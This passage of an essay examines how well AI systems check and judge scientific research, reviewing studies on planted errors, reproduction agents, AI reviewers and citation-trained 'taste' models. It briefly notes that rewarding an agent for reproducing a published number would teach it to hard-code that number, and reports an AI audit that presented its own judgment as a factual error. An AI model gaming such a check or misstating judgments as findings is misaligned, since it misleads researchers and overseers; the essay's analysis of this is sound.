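The bottom right cell is no longer unusual. Hullman's later post *Can peer review survive unrestricted AI use by reviewers?* describes the reviews for ICLR 2027, one of the largest machine-learning conferences. An AI-text detector scored about half of the reviews of her own submissions above 50%. Such detectors make mistakes, and her submissions are a small sample, but one reviewer told the authors that an AI tool had done the review because the reviewer lacked time.

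A language model's rating of a paper can look mechanical in a stronger sense. If an editor fixes the model, the instructions and the pass mark in advance, and sets up the software so that anyone who reruns it on the same paper gets the same score, the rating seems to meet every condition for a mechanical check.

The editor has checked only that this model gives this paper a 7, not that the paper is important. The score depends on what the model learned in training about the field and about what people tend to praise. A different model with the same instructions might give a 4, and rerunning either one would not show which was closer. The disagreement between the two AI graders about research integrity also left open which one was closer. A model trained to predict citations has the same limitation, however consistent its predictions are.

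If two programs disagree about a recalculated p-value, by contrast, someone can go through the arithmetic and find the mistake or the difference in the programs' rules. This is also true when one of the programs is a language model. A model that misreads 12% as 21% has done a mechanical check badly, and a person with the paper can prove it.

Confusing checking with judging can lead people to trust an automated verdict more than they should. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Objectivity* describes a common ideal of science in which personal interests and value judgments have no influence on results. A software rating still reflects some view of what matters in research, though it may seem closer to that ideal than a colleague's opinion because software has no career to protect. People who use the rating may not know what that view is or where it came from.

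### Where the line runs

The objections do rule out sorting whole papers, reviews or professions into mechanical and evaluative ones, because even a simple filter involves both kinds of work. For example, a journal might reject any paper whose main result holds in fewer than 70% of alternative analyses. Running the analyses and computing the share is mechanical, but it takes judgment to decide which analyses to include, why the limit should be 70%, and whether a paper below it deserves rejection.

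Individual steps can still be classed as mechanical or evaluative using a practical test. A step is mechanical if, when two competent people disagree about it, repeating the agreed procedure on the same artifacts would show who is right. If they would get the same numbers and still disagree, they are arguing about the procedure itself or what its result means. In the paired-test case, two checkers who get different values of z from McNemar's formula can settle the disagreement by redoing the calculation. If they disagree about whether the 500 questions are independent, they have to discuss the questions themselves.

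A step can move from judgment to mechanical checking. Once researchers agree that repeated questions call for a paired test, a program can enforce the rule and reviewers no longer have to consider it.

Hullman uses a similar division in her proposal for conferences. She wants the organizers to run validated AI tools once on every paper to check calculations, proofs and code and to trace claims to their evidence. The organizers could reject papers for clear failures and pass contestable findings to the reviewers, who would decide how much weight to give them and judge the paper's novelty and significance. Somebody still has to decide which failures are clear, because a paper may be missing a data file, for example, only because the data are confidential medical records.

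## Whether automation reaches checking first

Hullman proposes giving the checks to AI tools and leaving the judging to reviewers, which makes sense if the tools can check research better than they can judge it. Software already does some of the simplest checks. Statcheck, for example, has recalculated p-values since at least 2015 without machine learning. But most checks need work that a short program can't do, such as finding the right table in a paper, getting a stranger's code to run, or working out which of several files produced a number. AI systems can now attempt all of these tasks, but they can also write an opinion on a paper's importance, so it isn't obvious whether they will learn to check well before they learn to judge well.

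### The argument from scoring

The usual reason for expecting checking to come first is an argument about how AI systems learn:

1. AI systems improve fastest at tasks where a computer can score their answers cheaply and reliably.
2. Mechanical checks supply such scores.
3. Evaluative judgments do not.
4. So AI systems will become good at checking research before they become good at judging it.

The first premise became popular in 2025, when two AI researchers, Jason Wei and Andrej Karpathy, separately argued that AI masters a task sooner when its answers are easy to verify. It reflects a training method called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. A model attempts a problem many times, a program scores each attempt, and training makes the model more likely to repeat what it did in high-scoring attempts. Arithmetic problems suit this method because a computer can check millions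 of answers at almost no cost. The method is poorly suited to judging whether a research question was worth asking, because experts take a long time to answer and then disagree.

Miao, Mu and colleagues (2026) used the method in *Fisher-R1* to teach a model to test hypotheses. They needed thousands of problems with known answers, so they had a language model write programs that generate artificial data, along with a question about each dataset. Each program also runs the standard statistical test for that kind of data, and the resulting p-value is the answer key. The model being trained receives the question and the data but has to choose the test itself.

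Its score for an attempt is

R = 0.9 r_p + 0.1 r_c,

where r_c rewards the right conclusion and r_p rewards a p-value close to the one in the key:

r_p = exp(−|z(p̂) − z(p*)|).

Here p̂ is the p-value the model reports, p* is the one in the key, and z(p) is the test statistic that would give a p-value of p in an ordinary two-sided test. The full rule also caps z at 5 and gives no credit to attempts without runnable code. If p* is 0.04 and p̂ is 0.03, the z values are 2.05 and 2.17, r_p is 0.89 and the total score is 0.90. If p̂ is 0.20 instead, r_p falls to 0.46. Because 0.20 is above the 0.05 threshold, the model also reaches the wrong conclusion, and its total score is only 0.42.

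The training process then compares attempts at the same problem. If three attempts score 0.42 and one scores 0.90, the average is 0.54, and the process makes the steps in the best attempt more likely and the steps in the others less likely. When every attempt gets the same score, the comparison provides no training signal, so the process discards the group.

Miao and colleagues tested the trained model on P-Bench, a set of 425 problems held out of training and built from real data in economics, biology and medicine. On a single try, it succeeded 21% more often than DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a much more general model, or about 60 times for every 50 successes by DeepSeek-V4-Pro. It also outperformed OpenAI's GPT-5.4. This is good evidence for the first premise, because the training scores came from artificial data but the improvement carried over to real data.

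It is less helpful to the third premise. Choosing a statistical test is one of the judgments inside a check, and the general models often chose the wrong one. In one problem, the task was to determine whether two properties of tumors were related. GPT-5.4 identified a few extreme values that might distort the answer, but fitted a straight line to the data anyway and reported a highly significant relationship. A test based on ranks, which extreme values affect much less, finds no significant relationship. Rerunning GPT-5.4's code would not reveal the mistake, because the code did its calculation correctly. These failures fit the claim that AI reaches checking first, but the judgment then improved when the training scored it.

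So some judgments can be scored if someone writes an answer key. The key treats one analysis as correct, however, and when Aczel's team gave independent analysts the same claim and the same data, the analysts often estimated different effects. A model trained on a key learns to do what the people who wrote it would have done. If other experts would reasonably have done something else, the score is easy to produce but not very reliable.

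Mechanical checks can also work badly as training scores. If a trainer scored an agent on whether its rerun of a paper's code reproduces the published number, training would encourage the agent to hard-code that number.

### Planted errors

Finding an error is harder to score than calculating a p-value, because nobody has a complete list of the errors in real papers. Researchers therefore plant errors in manuscripts and count how many a reviewer finds. Human reviewers have usually found a third or fewer. In a 2008 study, 607 reviewers assessed clinical trial papers without knowing that the experimenters had added methodological errors, such as a faulty procedure for randomly assigning patients to treatments. The reviewers found about 27% of the added errors.

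In October 2026, a team led by Ruslan Rust of the University of Southern California posted a preprint, *Large language models detect methodological errors that human peer review misses in clinical trials*, which repeated this test with 15 language models. Geekweek, a Polish technology site, reported that the best model, Claude Opus 5.5, found 96% of the errors and the weakest found more than half. The average time per review ranged from 1.4 to 16.3 minutes across the models.

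Nihar Shah, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, told *Science* that the comparison is a little unfair because a language model doesn't stop looking. Nobody had asked the reviewers in 2008 to list every error. A reviewer who found three fatal errors in a paper with ten, recommended rejection and stopped there would score 30%, even though the editor had enough information to reject it. The models also benefited from newer standards for clinical trials, some of which researchers did not widely follow in 2008. The 27% is therefore a poor estimate of how many errors human reviewers can find when they look for all of them. It is still relevant to an editor who wants a full list of faults, because it measures what reviewers actually write down.

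The models might also have memorized the old papers during training. To test for this, Rust's team planted errors in 58 trials published in 2026, most of them after the models' training had ended, and cut off the models' internet access. The best model found 99% of the errors. Two AI models, Fable 5 and Opus 5, graded the reviews against a fixed answer key without being told who wrote them, according to the Russian news report *Large Language Models Detected Methodological Errors in Clinical Studies Better Than People* (Gomenyuk, 2026). Anthropic makes both graders and the winning model, so grades from people would be more convincing.

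Only some of these errors are mechanical. Anyone can see whether a paper mentions ethical approval, but it takes some knowledge of trials to recognize a biased way of assigning patients. Clinical trials follow unusually strict templates, and medical researchers have spent decades turning judgments about trial design into written rules. A model can use those rules to find violations, but it might do much worse in a field where researchers still argue about what a good study looks like.

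Other models have done badly on errors that are much closer to mechanical. In *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, Alharbi (2026) planted 145 contradictions in 55 papers submitted to ICLR. In one example, the abstract claimed that a method was 2.5 times faster, while the results still gave 2.25. Two open-weight models, Qwen2.5-VL and Pixtral-Large, together found 12.1% of the contradictions when asked for an ordinary review. Adding an instruction to compare the paper's claims with its tables and figures raised the rate to 22.2%. Neither model detected any of the trends that Alharbi had reversed, and half of the reviews based on text alone described figures the models had not been given.

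Both models were old by the time the study appeared. Gusev and Bernal Neira argue that a limitation measured on one model is evidence about that model on that date, and the record on planted errors supports them. In a 2023 test, GPT-4 spotted inserted errors in fewer than half of the manuscripts. *Evaluating the Ability of Large Language Models to Identify Adherence to CONSORT* tested models on the standard reporting guidelines for clinical trials. It concluded in November 2025 that they could recognize properly reported items but could not reliably detect omissions or methodological flaws. Rust's results came less than a year later. The studies used different papers and errors, so nobody can calculate a rate of progress from them, but models are clearly getting better at detecting errors.

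Alharbi's results show that AI systems can start imitating a reviewer's judgment before they can check reliably. His models wrote complete reviews, with scores, strengths and weaknesses, but missed seven out of eight contradictions and could not reliably compare two numbers in the same paper.

### Errors in published papers

Planted errors may be easier or harder to find than accidental ones. Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025), in *To Err Is Human*, looked for accidental errors in 2,500 papers from NeurIPS, ICLR and the journal TMLR. They used GPT-5 twice on each paper, first to find mistakes and then to remove false alarms. They told it to report only objective mistakes, such as wrong formulas, invalid steps in proofs, miscalculations and tables that contradict the text, and to ignore experimental design, novelty and writing quality.

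The checker found an average of 4.66 mistakes per paper. For NeurIPS papers, the average rose from 3.8 in 2021 to 5.9 in 2025. Longer appendices could explain some of the increase, but the average also rose when the team gave the checker only the first ten pages of each paper.

To find out how often the checker was right, the researchers examined all 316 mistakes it had reported in 60 papers and confirmed 263, a precision of 83.2%. To find out how much it missed, they took five of their own papers, made three copies of each and planted six mistakes in every copy. The checker found 60.0% of the 90 planted mistakes. It did best on mathematics (66.7%) and worst on references to the wrong equation, table or figure (53.8%), though a person could check those most easily of all. If both rates applied to the whole sample, the average paper would contain

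4.66 × 0.832 / 0.600 ≈ 6.5

real mistakes. This is a rough figure, because the team measured precision only on papers with at least one potentially serious mistake, and the authors of a paper may plant different mistakes from the ones they make.

An objective mistake is one with a right answer, but finding it may take more than a mechanical check. One paper reported training on the first 15 million sentence pairs of a dataset that it said contained 30 million. The model checking the paper objected that the dataset has only about 0.3 million pairs. The model had no search tool, so that figure must have come from its training. No fixed procedure would have led a checker to that sentence, but once the model had flagged it, anyone could open the dataset and count the pairs.

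Much of the value of AI checkers lies in finding possible errors that people can then confirm. Qazinform's *AI uncovers decades-old mistakes in scientific papers* describes how Sebastian Pios, a chemist at Zhejiang Lab in China, was using an AI model to predict boiling points when he noticed that it kept disagreeing with a reference database more than 75 years old. He assumed the model was wrong, but when he checked the original literature, he found that the error was in the database. The predictions alone did not prove the database wrong, but they helped him locate the error.

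Bianchi and colleagues left out subjective questions, so their study can't show whether the checker is better at objective ones. It does include one small test of judgment, in which both the checker and the researchers marked which of the 263 confirmed mistakes were substantive, meaning serious enough to change a result, alter its interpretation or confuse a typical reader. The checker marked 76 and the researchers marked 86, with 62 in common. The researchers therefore agreed with 82% of the checker's choices, almost exactly the share of its reported mistakes that turned out to be real. Here the checker did about as well at judging mistakes as at finding them, but deciding whether an error matters to a paper is much easier than deciding whether the paper matters to a field.

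### Rerunning other people's analyses

The best controlled comparison of AI and human performance at rerunning analyses found the opposite of early success for automation. The scoring argument would lead one to expect such success, because rerunning an analysis fits the definition of a mechanical check better than reading a paper for mistakes does. In *AI-Assisted Teams Outperform AI-Led Teams but Not Human-Only Teams*, Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues (2026) divided 288 researchers into 103 teams and gave each team a published study in economics, political science or psychology, with its data and code. The teams had seven hours to reproduce selected results, look for coding errors and propose up to two robustness checks. Each team was randomly assigned to work without AI, use ChatGPT as an assistant, or let ChatGPT lead with minimal human oversight.

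The teams without AI reproduced the results 94% of the time, the teams with an AI assistant 91%, and the AI-led teams 37%. The AI-led teams also took longer, found fewer coding errors of every kind and proposed weaker robustness checks. The assistant brought no measurable benefit, and the teams that used it found fewer major coding errors than the teams without AI. Overreliance on AI would explain that difference, but the researchers don't know whether the assistant caused people to look less carefully.

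The events ran from February to November 2024, so the 37% is the success rate of people who gave that year's ChatGPT files and followed its instructions. Brodeur and colleagues call the figure a likely lower bound on what AI can do. They also point out that a manual reproduction costs hundreds of dollars, so that rate could be useful for papers that nobody would otherwise check.

Agents in 2026 can install software, run code and repair many of their own mistakes. SAI Labs, a company that evaluates research, used them to check 168 papers chosen for oral presentation at ICML 2026, another large machine-learning conference. The agents extracted each paper's main claims, downloaded the supporting materials, reran the experiments where possible and compared the results. Qazinform reports that 92 of the papers had at least five testable claims. The agents reproduced more than two of those claims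 in only 34 papers, and more than 80% of them in only eight.

This isn't a failure rate for the papers, because an agent can fail to reproduce a claim even when the claim is true. The authors may have left out a file, the experiment may need more computing power than the agent has, or the agent may have made a mistake. Brodeur's team could distinguish problems with the papers from problems with the checking, because people had succeeded with nearly all of the studies that the AI-led teams worked on. The audit can't do this without a similar group of people working on the ICML papers.

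Missing files, which hinder checking but not judging, are probably a large part of the explanation. Of the 92 repositories that Shen and colleagues had to leave out of their audit, ten lacked the code and 79 lacked a dataset or a trained model. A more capable agent could perhaps rewrite missing code from the description, but it can't recover data that nobody kept, even if it was trained on perfect scores.

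Queen, Ciucă and colleagues (2026), in *DiscoveryAgent*, measured how much difference the files make. They took 50 claims from a research agent's report on classifying stars and altered 25 of them to make the results look better. A second agent then tried to identify the altered claims. The researchers scored it with

F1 = 2PR / (P + R),

where P is the share of its accusations that were correct and R is the share of the altered claims that it found. With access to the full record of the research, the auditing agent scored 0.965 out of a possible 1. With only the report, the same model scored 0.268. An auditor who accused every claim would be right half the time and miss nothing, for a score of 0.67, so the agent with only the report did worse than an auditor who never read it.

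How well the record was organized also mattered. A report from a different research agent, whose record was less orderly, claimed that 58.7% of the stars had measurements of a certain kind, when the true figure was 44.3%. Only three of the six audits that covered this error caught it, because the data summary referred to another file for the right number instead of stating it.

Queen and colleagues also gave eight people one hour to find planted errors in a paper. The four who could use an auditing agent found an average of 3.50 errors, while the four who had only the paper and the code found 0.25. The first group also had more detailed records of the research, so the agent may explain only part of the difference. The trial was very small, although a difference this large is hard to dismiss.

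### Seventy-two student projects

None of these studies compared the same AI system with people on both kinds of scrutiny of the same work. *Jagged AI in Scientific Peer Review* (Lee, Szegda and colleagues, 2026) comes closest. It collected 72 student projects from a graduate statistics course at the University of Michigan. Each project modeled a process that can't be fully observed, such as the spread of a disease, using the data it leaves behind, such as reported cases. About five other students had reviewed each project with access to its code, and the instructor had checked their comments, added more and combined them into a single review.

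In April and May 2026, the researchers had four Claude Sonnet 4.6 agents review every project. The agents could read and run the code and raise up to 15 criticisms each. One had no special instructions. The other three had a checklist for this kind of analysis, and some also had course notes or extra steps for testing their own criticisms.

The agents raised between 32% and 36% of the issues in the human reviews, with no statistically significant difference between the four. Most of their criticisms were ones that no person had made. The agent without special instructions mostly found faults in code and data, including:

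- a disease model that counted recoveries where it should have counted new infections
- a stock analysis that assumed 365 trading days in a year instead of about 252
- data loaded in reverse chronological order
- results in the report that the code did not produce

In many of these cases the code ran without an error message but calculated the wrong thing. A student could have found the faults by reading the code closely, but that takes a long time.

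The human reviewers raised 271 issues that all four agents missed, or nearly four per project:

| What people criticized | Issues all four agents missed |
|---|---|
| Argument and narrative | 79 (29%) |
| Statistical and scientific interpretation | 77 (28%) |
| Presentation and figures | 60 (22%) |
| How to improve the model | 40 (15%) |
| Subject knowledge and context of the data | 15 (6%) |

Some students found that a wide range of values for a parameter fitted the data about equally well. People recognized that the data could not determine the parameter, while the agents thought the search for the best value was faulty. One reviewer questioned a dataset's criteria for calling an election "free and fair." Others noticed that the conclusions did not follow from the evidence, or that a project added nothing to earlier work.

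This appears to be the pattern the scoring argument predicts, but a count of misses can mislead when people raise some kinds of issue more often than others. If people had raised 90 issues of interpretation and 10 coding errors, and the agents had missed 60% of each, interpretation would account for 54 of the 60 misses, or 90%, even though the agents were equally good at both. Such an imbalance is less likely to explain the pattern here, because the criticisms the agents raised on their own concentrated on code, data and technical method.

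The two lists also don't separate neatly into mechanical checks and judgments. Missing captions, undefined symbols and time axes that run backwards are presentation problems that a person could check for mechanically. The agents criticized parameter choices for lacking a statistical justification, which is a judgment. They seem to miss visual problems as well as evaluative ones.

The checklist had a large effect on one judgment, whether a complicated model is worth having. That depends partly on whether it beats a simple one, so a good reviewer asks for the comparison. In the 16 first-semester projects, an agent with the checklist and course notes complained about a missing comparison in about 13, while the agent without them never mentioned it as a separate major problem. The model could apply the judgment once somebody had written it down as a rule. But the agents with the checklist noticed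 fewer coding errors than the one without it, so their instructions seem to have changed what they looked for without making them better reviewers overall.

AI also did much of the work of comparing the reviews. Claude agents decided which criticisms matched, and Claude sorted the 271 misses into categories. When the researchers inspected matches by hand, they rated 75% clearly correct, 7.4% incorrect, and the rest debatable. They verified some of the agents' new criticisms in case studies, but they call the agents' technical findings plausible rather than proven, and some may have been false alarms.

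### The cost of false alarms

False alarms matter more as a tool examines more papers, because most papers don't have any given flaw. Geekweek reports that the models in Rust's study flagged problems in 14% to 29% of cases where nobody had planted one. An editor might use a model to look for one kind of flaw in 1,000 papers, 50 of which have it. A model that catches 96% of the flaws would find 48. If it also wrongly flagged 14% of the 950 papers without the flaw, it would raise 133 false alarms, and only about one warning in four would be right. At a false alarm rate of 29%, only about one in seven would be right.

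Some warnings counted as false may be correct, because real papers have flaws that nobody planted. The models also criticized unaltered papers from *JAMA* and *The New England Journal of Medicine*. The most common criticism was that the results did not sufficiently support the conclusions. Someone has to read the paper to decide whether that criticism is fair, whereas a claim that two numbers disagree takes a few seconds to confirm.

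*In defense of astrophysics* (Durrett, 2026) describes what can happen when people publish the warnings without doing this work. A widely shared post claimed that Claude Opus 5.5 had helped audit 50,000 papers and find nearly 1,000 major errors. But most of the papers got only a shallow screening for things like plagiarism and retractions, which found very little. The website's 872 "major errors" came from a closer look at 659 papers.

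Durrett, a computer scientist who works with astronomers, asked the astrophysicist Paul Torrey to look at a few of the alleged errors. The first was a paper's claim that simulations of galaxies agreed with observations. The AI system had flagged it on the grounds that the agreement depended on combining different methods of calibrating the observations. Torrey thought the paper's wording was perhaps generous, but supported by the evidence and not an error. He also found that the system's proposed correction relied heavily on a single calibration, which astronomers generally avoid doing. Torrey had little reason to favor the paper, since he coauthored one of the studies that criticize its claim.

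Torrey looked only at papers he already knew, so his examples don't give an error rate for the audit, but they do show why it went wrong. How closely a simulation must match observations to count as agreeing with them is a matter of judgment. The audit listed its own judgment on this as an error in the paper, as if it had found a mistake in arithmetic. Rejecting that finding took an expert who knew which calibrations other astronomers trust.

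False alarms do much less harm when they reach a paper's author before publication. An author can often tell quickly whether a criticism is wrong, and nobody else has to see it. Google offered a Paper Assistant Tool to people submitting to ICML 2026. According to Qazinform, in a survey of 733 of them, 35% said the tool had identified errors in their manuscripts, and 31%, possibly including many of the same people, said its feedback had led them to run more experiments.

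### Learning to judge without scores

The scoring argument depends on the assumption that a model learns a skill mainly from scores on its own answers. But before any training of that kind, a language model learns to predict the next word in an enormous amount of human writing, including textbooks, referee reports and arguments about which papers matter. A computer can score those predictions mechanically because the text contains the next word. Mechanical scoring can therefore teach a model to imitate judgments that nobody has scored.

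Rust's results may be an example. Geekweek reports that all 15 models found more than half of the planted errors, though none had received special training in assessing medical papers. They may have learned what a badly run trial looks like from text about trials. Scored training in mathematics and programming may also have made them better at careful reasoning in general, and this skill may have carried over to medicine.

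Researchers could tell these explanations apart by testing the same model before and after its scored training, on planted errors and questions of judgment. If the training improved only the model's ability to find errors, the scoring argument would be right about why checking comes first. If both abilities improved about equally, scores would give no reason to expect either to come first.

The evidence so far supports a weaker conclusion than the argument does. The models of 2026 are very good at finding errors that people can confirm from a complete set of files, and in the Michigan projects they were better at this than at interpreting results. They have also become good at some judgments, especially in fields like clinical trials that have written down many of their standards. But they still can't do many mechanical checks because the files are missing.

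Scores also affect how easily people can tell whether an AI system has learned a skill or only imitates it. A reader can check a model's claim that a dataset has 0.3 million pairs instead of 30 million by counting them. Its judgment that a paper is unimportant can't be checked this way, and agreement from human reviewers may only show that the model has learned what reviewers usually write.

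## How well AI systems judge research

Three colleagues could each judge the truthfulness paper well in a different way. One points out that the trained model declined half of the questions. Another compares the paper with others on the topic and says which will matter most to the field. The third decides what to do next, perhaps trying a one-line instruction before anyone pays to train a larger model. Someone can be good at one of these tasks and bad at the others, and many sharp critics never have an idea worth testing.

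AI systems may be just as uneven, but studies tend to report on one of these abilities and call it something general, such as "judgment" or "taste." For example, a finding that AI systems write better reviews than people is no evidence that they can choose a good experiment.

### Criticizing a paper

Most earlier tests of AI reviewers measured whether they reach the same verdict as people. Matching verdicts are weak evidence of good criticism, because two reviewers can both recommend rejection when one has found a fatal flaw and the other has listed typos. Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026) instead had scientists grade each criticism individually in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*.

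One study used 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals for which both the original manuscript and the human reviews were public. Three AI agents, running on GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro, reviewed the same manuscripts and could open the figures, the supplementary files and any code the authors had submitted. This produced 2,960 separate criticisms. Forty-five scientists from matching subfields spent 469 hours grading them.

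The graders first decided whether each criticism was correct, meaning that the problem existed in the paper. They then rated the correct criticisms as significant, marginal or better left out, and decided whether the reviewer had given enough evidence for those rated significant or marginal. On a composite of the three grades, GPT-5.2 scored 60.0% and the best human reviewer of each paper scored 48.2% (p = 0.009). The other two AI reviewers did about as well as the best human. This is a demanding comparison because the researchers picked each paper's best human reviewer after the grading.

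The AI reviewers made more incorrect criticisms than the best human reviewer, but they made up for it with correct criticisms that were more often significant and better supported. One AI reviewer objected that a program for simulating molecules could fail when some of its training examples became nearly identical. It quoted the line of code responsible and a warning from the software's documentation, then ran the calculation on such a case and got an error. A human reviewer of the same paper asked whether the authors would recommend combining their method with a more accurate type of calculation, since that could be an important application. The human reviewer cited no evidence but said more about what the method might be good for.

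The evidence grade probably helped the AI systems, because their review format called for supporting quotations, while the human reviewers had written for editors and authors in whatever form they liked. The researchers also told the AI reviewers to make at most five criticisms per paper. The AI reviews averaged 4.2 criticisms and the human reviews 8.8. If the composite score is roughly the share of criticisms that are good, 60.0% of 4.2 is about 2.5 good criticisms and 48.2% of 8.8 is about 4.2. These averages cover all the AI and human reviewers, so the numbers for GPT-5.2 and the best humans could differ. A human reviewer asked for only their five strongest points might well have scored higher, and an author who wants to hear about every real problem might prefer the longer review.

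An AI reviewer raised 27.1% of the points in a given human review, about as many as another human did (25.8%), and 26% of the AI criticisms had no human counterpart. AI reviewers repeated each other more than humans did. On a separate measure, the overlap was 21.0% between pairs of AI reviewers and 3.1% between pairs of humans. The three models came from three companies, so using several suppliers is not enough to give an editor a variety of opinions.

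Kim and colleagues list 16 recurring weaknesses of the AI reviewers that the human reviewers did not share. Three account for most of the incorrect criticisms: not knowing the methods a subfield accepts, losing track of material spread over a long paper and its supplements, and treating minor issues as major ones. The astrophysics audit that Durrett describes also went wrong because of too little knowledge of a subfield's methods. Journals eventually accepted all 82 papers in Kim and colleagues' study, so it can't show how AI reviewers treat bad papers.

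AI won by a much larger margin in another comparison. Gary King and Steven Worthington of Harvard University run rapidPeer, a service that pays academics to review their colleagues' drafts. Times Higher Education reports that they took 134 of its reviews, covering 124 papers, and had Anthropic's Claude Opus review the same papers. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 rated the AI review better in every pair. Three former journal editors judged ten of the pairs and preferred the AI review 87% of the time. If each editor judged all ten, that is 26 of 30 judgments. King said they had expected to find a good justification for human reviewing, and the result went against their own interests. Their paper has not been peer reviewed.

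Paul Musgrave, a political scientist, objects that the judges saw the reviews but not the papers, so they could tell whether a criticism was clear and detailed but not whether it was true. In the *Nature* study, where the graders did know the papers, correctness was the measure on which the AI reviewers did worse than the best human.

He also points out that AI systems tend to prefer AI-written text, and that King and Worthington did not test whether the judges were responding to style or substance. They could have had an AI system rewrite the human reviews without changing the points. If the judges preferred the rewritten versions, at least part of the AI reviewers' advantage would come from style.

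Musgrave also objects to the scoring criteria, which covered seven areas, including sources, framing, and figures and tables. He thinks a good human reviewer finds the few things that matter rather than listing every fault. A reviewer who told the truthfulness team only that its model had declined half the questions would score badly on these criteria, even though no other comment would help the team more. Some of these objections came from a review of the paper that Musgrave had asked Claude Opus 5.5 to write. He still opposes replacing human judgment, but he concedes that the quality of this review supports King and Worthington's case.

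The study of *Nature*-family papers is the better evidence because its graders could recognize a false criticism. It supports the claim that each criticism from a good AI reviewer is worth about as much as one from a good human reviewer, which is more modest than King and Worthington's claim. All three of the study's models now have newer versions, which may do better.

### Rating a paper's importance

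A critic can work on one paper at a time, but saying how important a paper is means comparing it with others. Tong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, trained models to make such comparisons, using citations as the answer key. Their method has five steps:

1. Collect 2.1 million papers from an online archive, published through 2024.
2. Pair papers from the same field and period where one has significantly more citations than the other. This gave 720,341 pairs.
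3. Show the model the two titles and abstracts, and have it reason about them and pick the paper with more citations. It makes several attempts at each pair.
4. Give an attempt a reward of 1 if it picked the right paper and 0 if it didn't.
5. Compare the attempts at the same pair, and make the reasoning in the successful ones more likely.

The matching in step 2 matters because older papers and papers in large fields usually have more citations. Without it, a model could score well using only the date and the field.

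Step 5 works much like the training of Miao's statistics model, with citations as the answer key instead of a p-value. Each attempt gets a score called an advantage,

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of r) / (standard deviation of r),

where rᵢ is the reward for attempt i. If two of eight attempts are right, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. The right attempts get an advantage of 1.73 and the wrong ones −0.58. A rare success therefore changes the model more than a common one.

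Training raised a 30-billion-parameter model's accuracy on 1,000 new pairs of papers from 69.7% to 82.7%. A pair counts as correct only if the model picks the right paper in both orders, so random guessing would score 25%. The trained model did just as well (83.1%) on 904 pairs of papers from 2025, after the period its training pairs came from.

The model may not have needed the special training to learn this. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored 81.6% on the same 1,000 pairs without that training, which fits the suggestion that models pick up some judgments from ordinary text, without anyone scoring them. The task was also easier than rating papers in general, because the researchers left out pairs with similar citation counts.

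Tong and colleagues define a paper's potential impact as the total number of citations it is expected to receive. The model is good at judging impact by that definition. Researchers usually cite a method when they build on it, so a large number of citations is some evidence that other people found a paper useful.

Researchers sometimes cite a paper as background or to say that its result is wrong. Citations also depend heavily on how many people work on a topic, even within one field. In one example from Tong and colleagues, their model correctly picked a paper on an optimization algorithm over one on creating training data. Its reasoning was that optimization algorithms stay relevant for longer, while methods for preparing data change quickly. That is a sensible forecast of what other researchers will work on, but a reader could make it without knowing whether either method works.

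The model also could not detect this, because it reads only titles and abstracts. The truthfulness team's abstract would report that falsehoods fell by half, whether or not the paper mentioned the declined questions. The paper would have 350 citations if 300 later papers used the method and 50 more explained what was wrong with it, but it might have very few if it had instead persuaded everyone to stop working on a hopeless approach.

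The researchers then used their trained judge to train another model to propose research ideas. The second model writes a group of ideas, the judge compares every pair, and each idea's reward is the share of its comparisons that it wins. In a group of four, an idea that beats two of the other three gets 0.67. Calculating this reward requires no experiments, so the training rewards ideas that sound like heavily cited papers, whether or not they would work.

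Other systems are graded against a conference's decisions. In *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research*, Yamada, Lange and colleagues (2026) built a research agent called The AI Scientist and an automated reviewer to grade its papers. The reviewer writes five reviews of a paper, then reads all five and decides whether to accept the paper. The team tested the reviewer on papers submitted to ICLR and compared the results with a 2021 NeurIPS experiment that measured how well human reviewers agree.

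They report that the automated reviewer performs on par with people. This rests partly on balanced accuracy, the average of two rates: the share of accepted papers that a reviewer would accept, and the share of rejected papers that it would reject. The automated reviewer and the human reviewers have the same balanced accuracy, but they make opposite mistakes:

| | Human reviewers (NeurIPS 2021) | Automated reviewer (ICLR 2025) |
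|---|---|---|
| Accepts a paper the conference rejected | 17% | 52% |
| Rejects a paper the conference accepted | 52% | 17% |
| Balanced accuracy | 66% | 66% |

The difference matters when most papers deserve rejection. ICLR accepted 32% of submissions in 2025, or 320 out of every 1,000. At the rates in the table, the automated reviewer would accept 266 of those 320 and also 354 of the other 680, so the conference had rejected more than half of the 620 papers the reviewer would accept. Human reviewers with the NeurIPS error rates would accept about 270 papers, 116 of them wrongly.

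A lenient reviewer can still rank papers in the right order. Yamada and colleagues rely on this when they use their reviewer to show that newer models write better papers. They also submitted three of their agent's papers to an ICLR workshop, where human reviewers knew that some submissions were AI-generated but not which ones. One paper scored well enough for acceptance, though the workshop accepted 70% of submissions. The team thought none of the three was good enough for the main conference.

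Testing whether AI and human ratings correlate requires both kinds of rating for the same papers. In *MLReplicate*, Gaddipati, Muhammed and colleagues (2026) gave six research agents the questions behind eight award-winning papers. The agents produced 45 manuscripts, of which 37 were long enough to review. Three AI reviewers accepted ten of the 37, and experienced human reviewers then rated those ten.

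The overall ratings had a weak correlation of 0.29, which was not statistically significant. Agreement was much stronger on two narrower questions, at 0.77 for soundness and 0.84 for the significance of the contribution. The highest agreement was therefore on a question of evaluative judgment, which would be surprising if AI found mechanical matters easier.

I'd put little weight on any of these correlations, because they come from at most ten papers. With a sample that small, a measured correlation of 0.29 is compatible with true values from about −0.4 to 0.8. The humans also saw only papers that the AI reviewers had liked, and this narrower range makes agreement harder to detect. A correlation also doesn't reflect how harsh the ratings are. If the AI reviewers gave three papers 4, 5 and 6 while people gave them 1, 2 and 3, the correlation would be perfect. The humans here were much harsher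 than the AI reviewers, and they reported fabricated or unsupported claims in 59% of their reviews.

Outside computer science, the company QED Science has rated 57,455 biology preprints (papers posted before peer review) on originality and validity, and published a list of the top 1%. According to The Scientist, its scores broadly agreed with the rank of the journals that later published some of the papers. The company then paired papers on which its scores and journal rank conflicted, and asked experts which paper was better without telling them where the papers had appeared. The experts agreed with the QED score 75% of the time.

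This is a better test than agreement with journal rank, because a score that only copied journal rank could not outperform it. But the result shows only that the score does better where the two conflict, and the figure comes from the company's own white paper. Simon Spichak, a correspondent for the medical publisher JMIR, calls the ranking polarizing. Pedro Beltrao, a biologist who was not involved in developing the score, told The Scientist that it probably captures one dimension of quality and that nobody should use such a metric to evaluate careers.

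### Choosing what to test next

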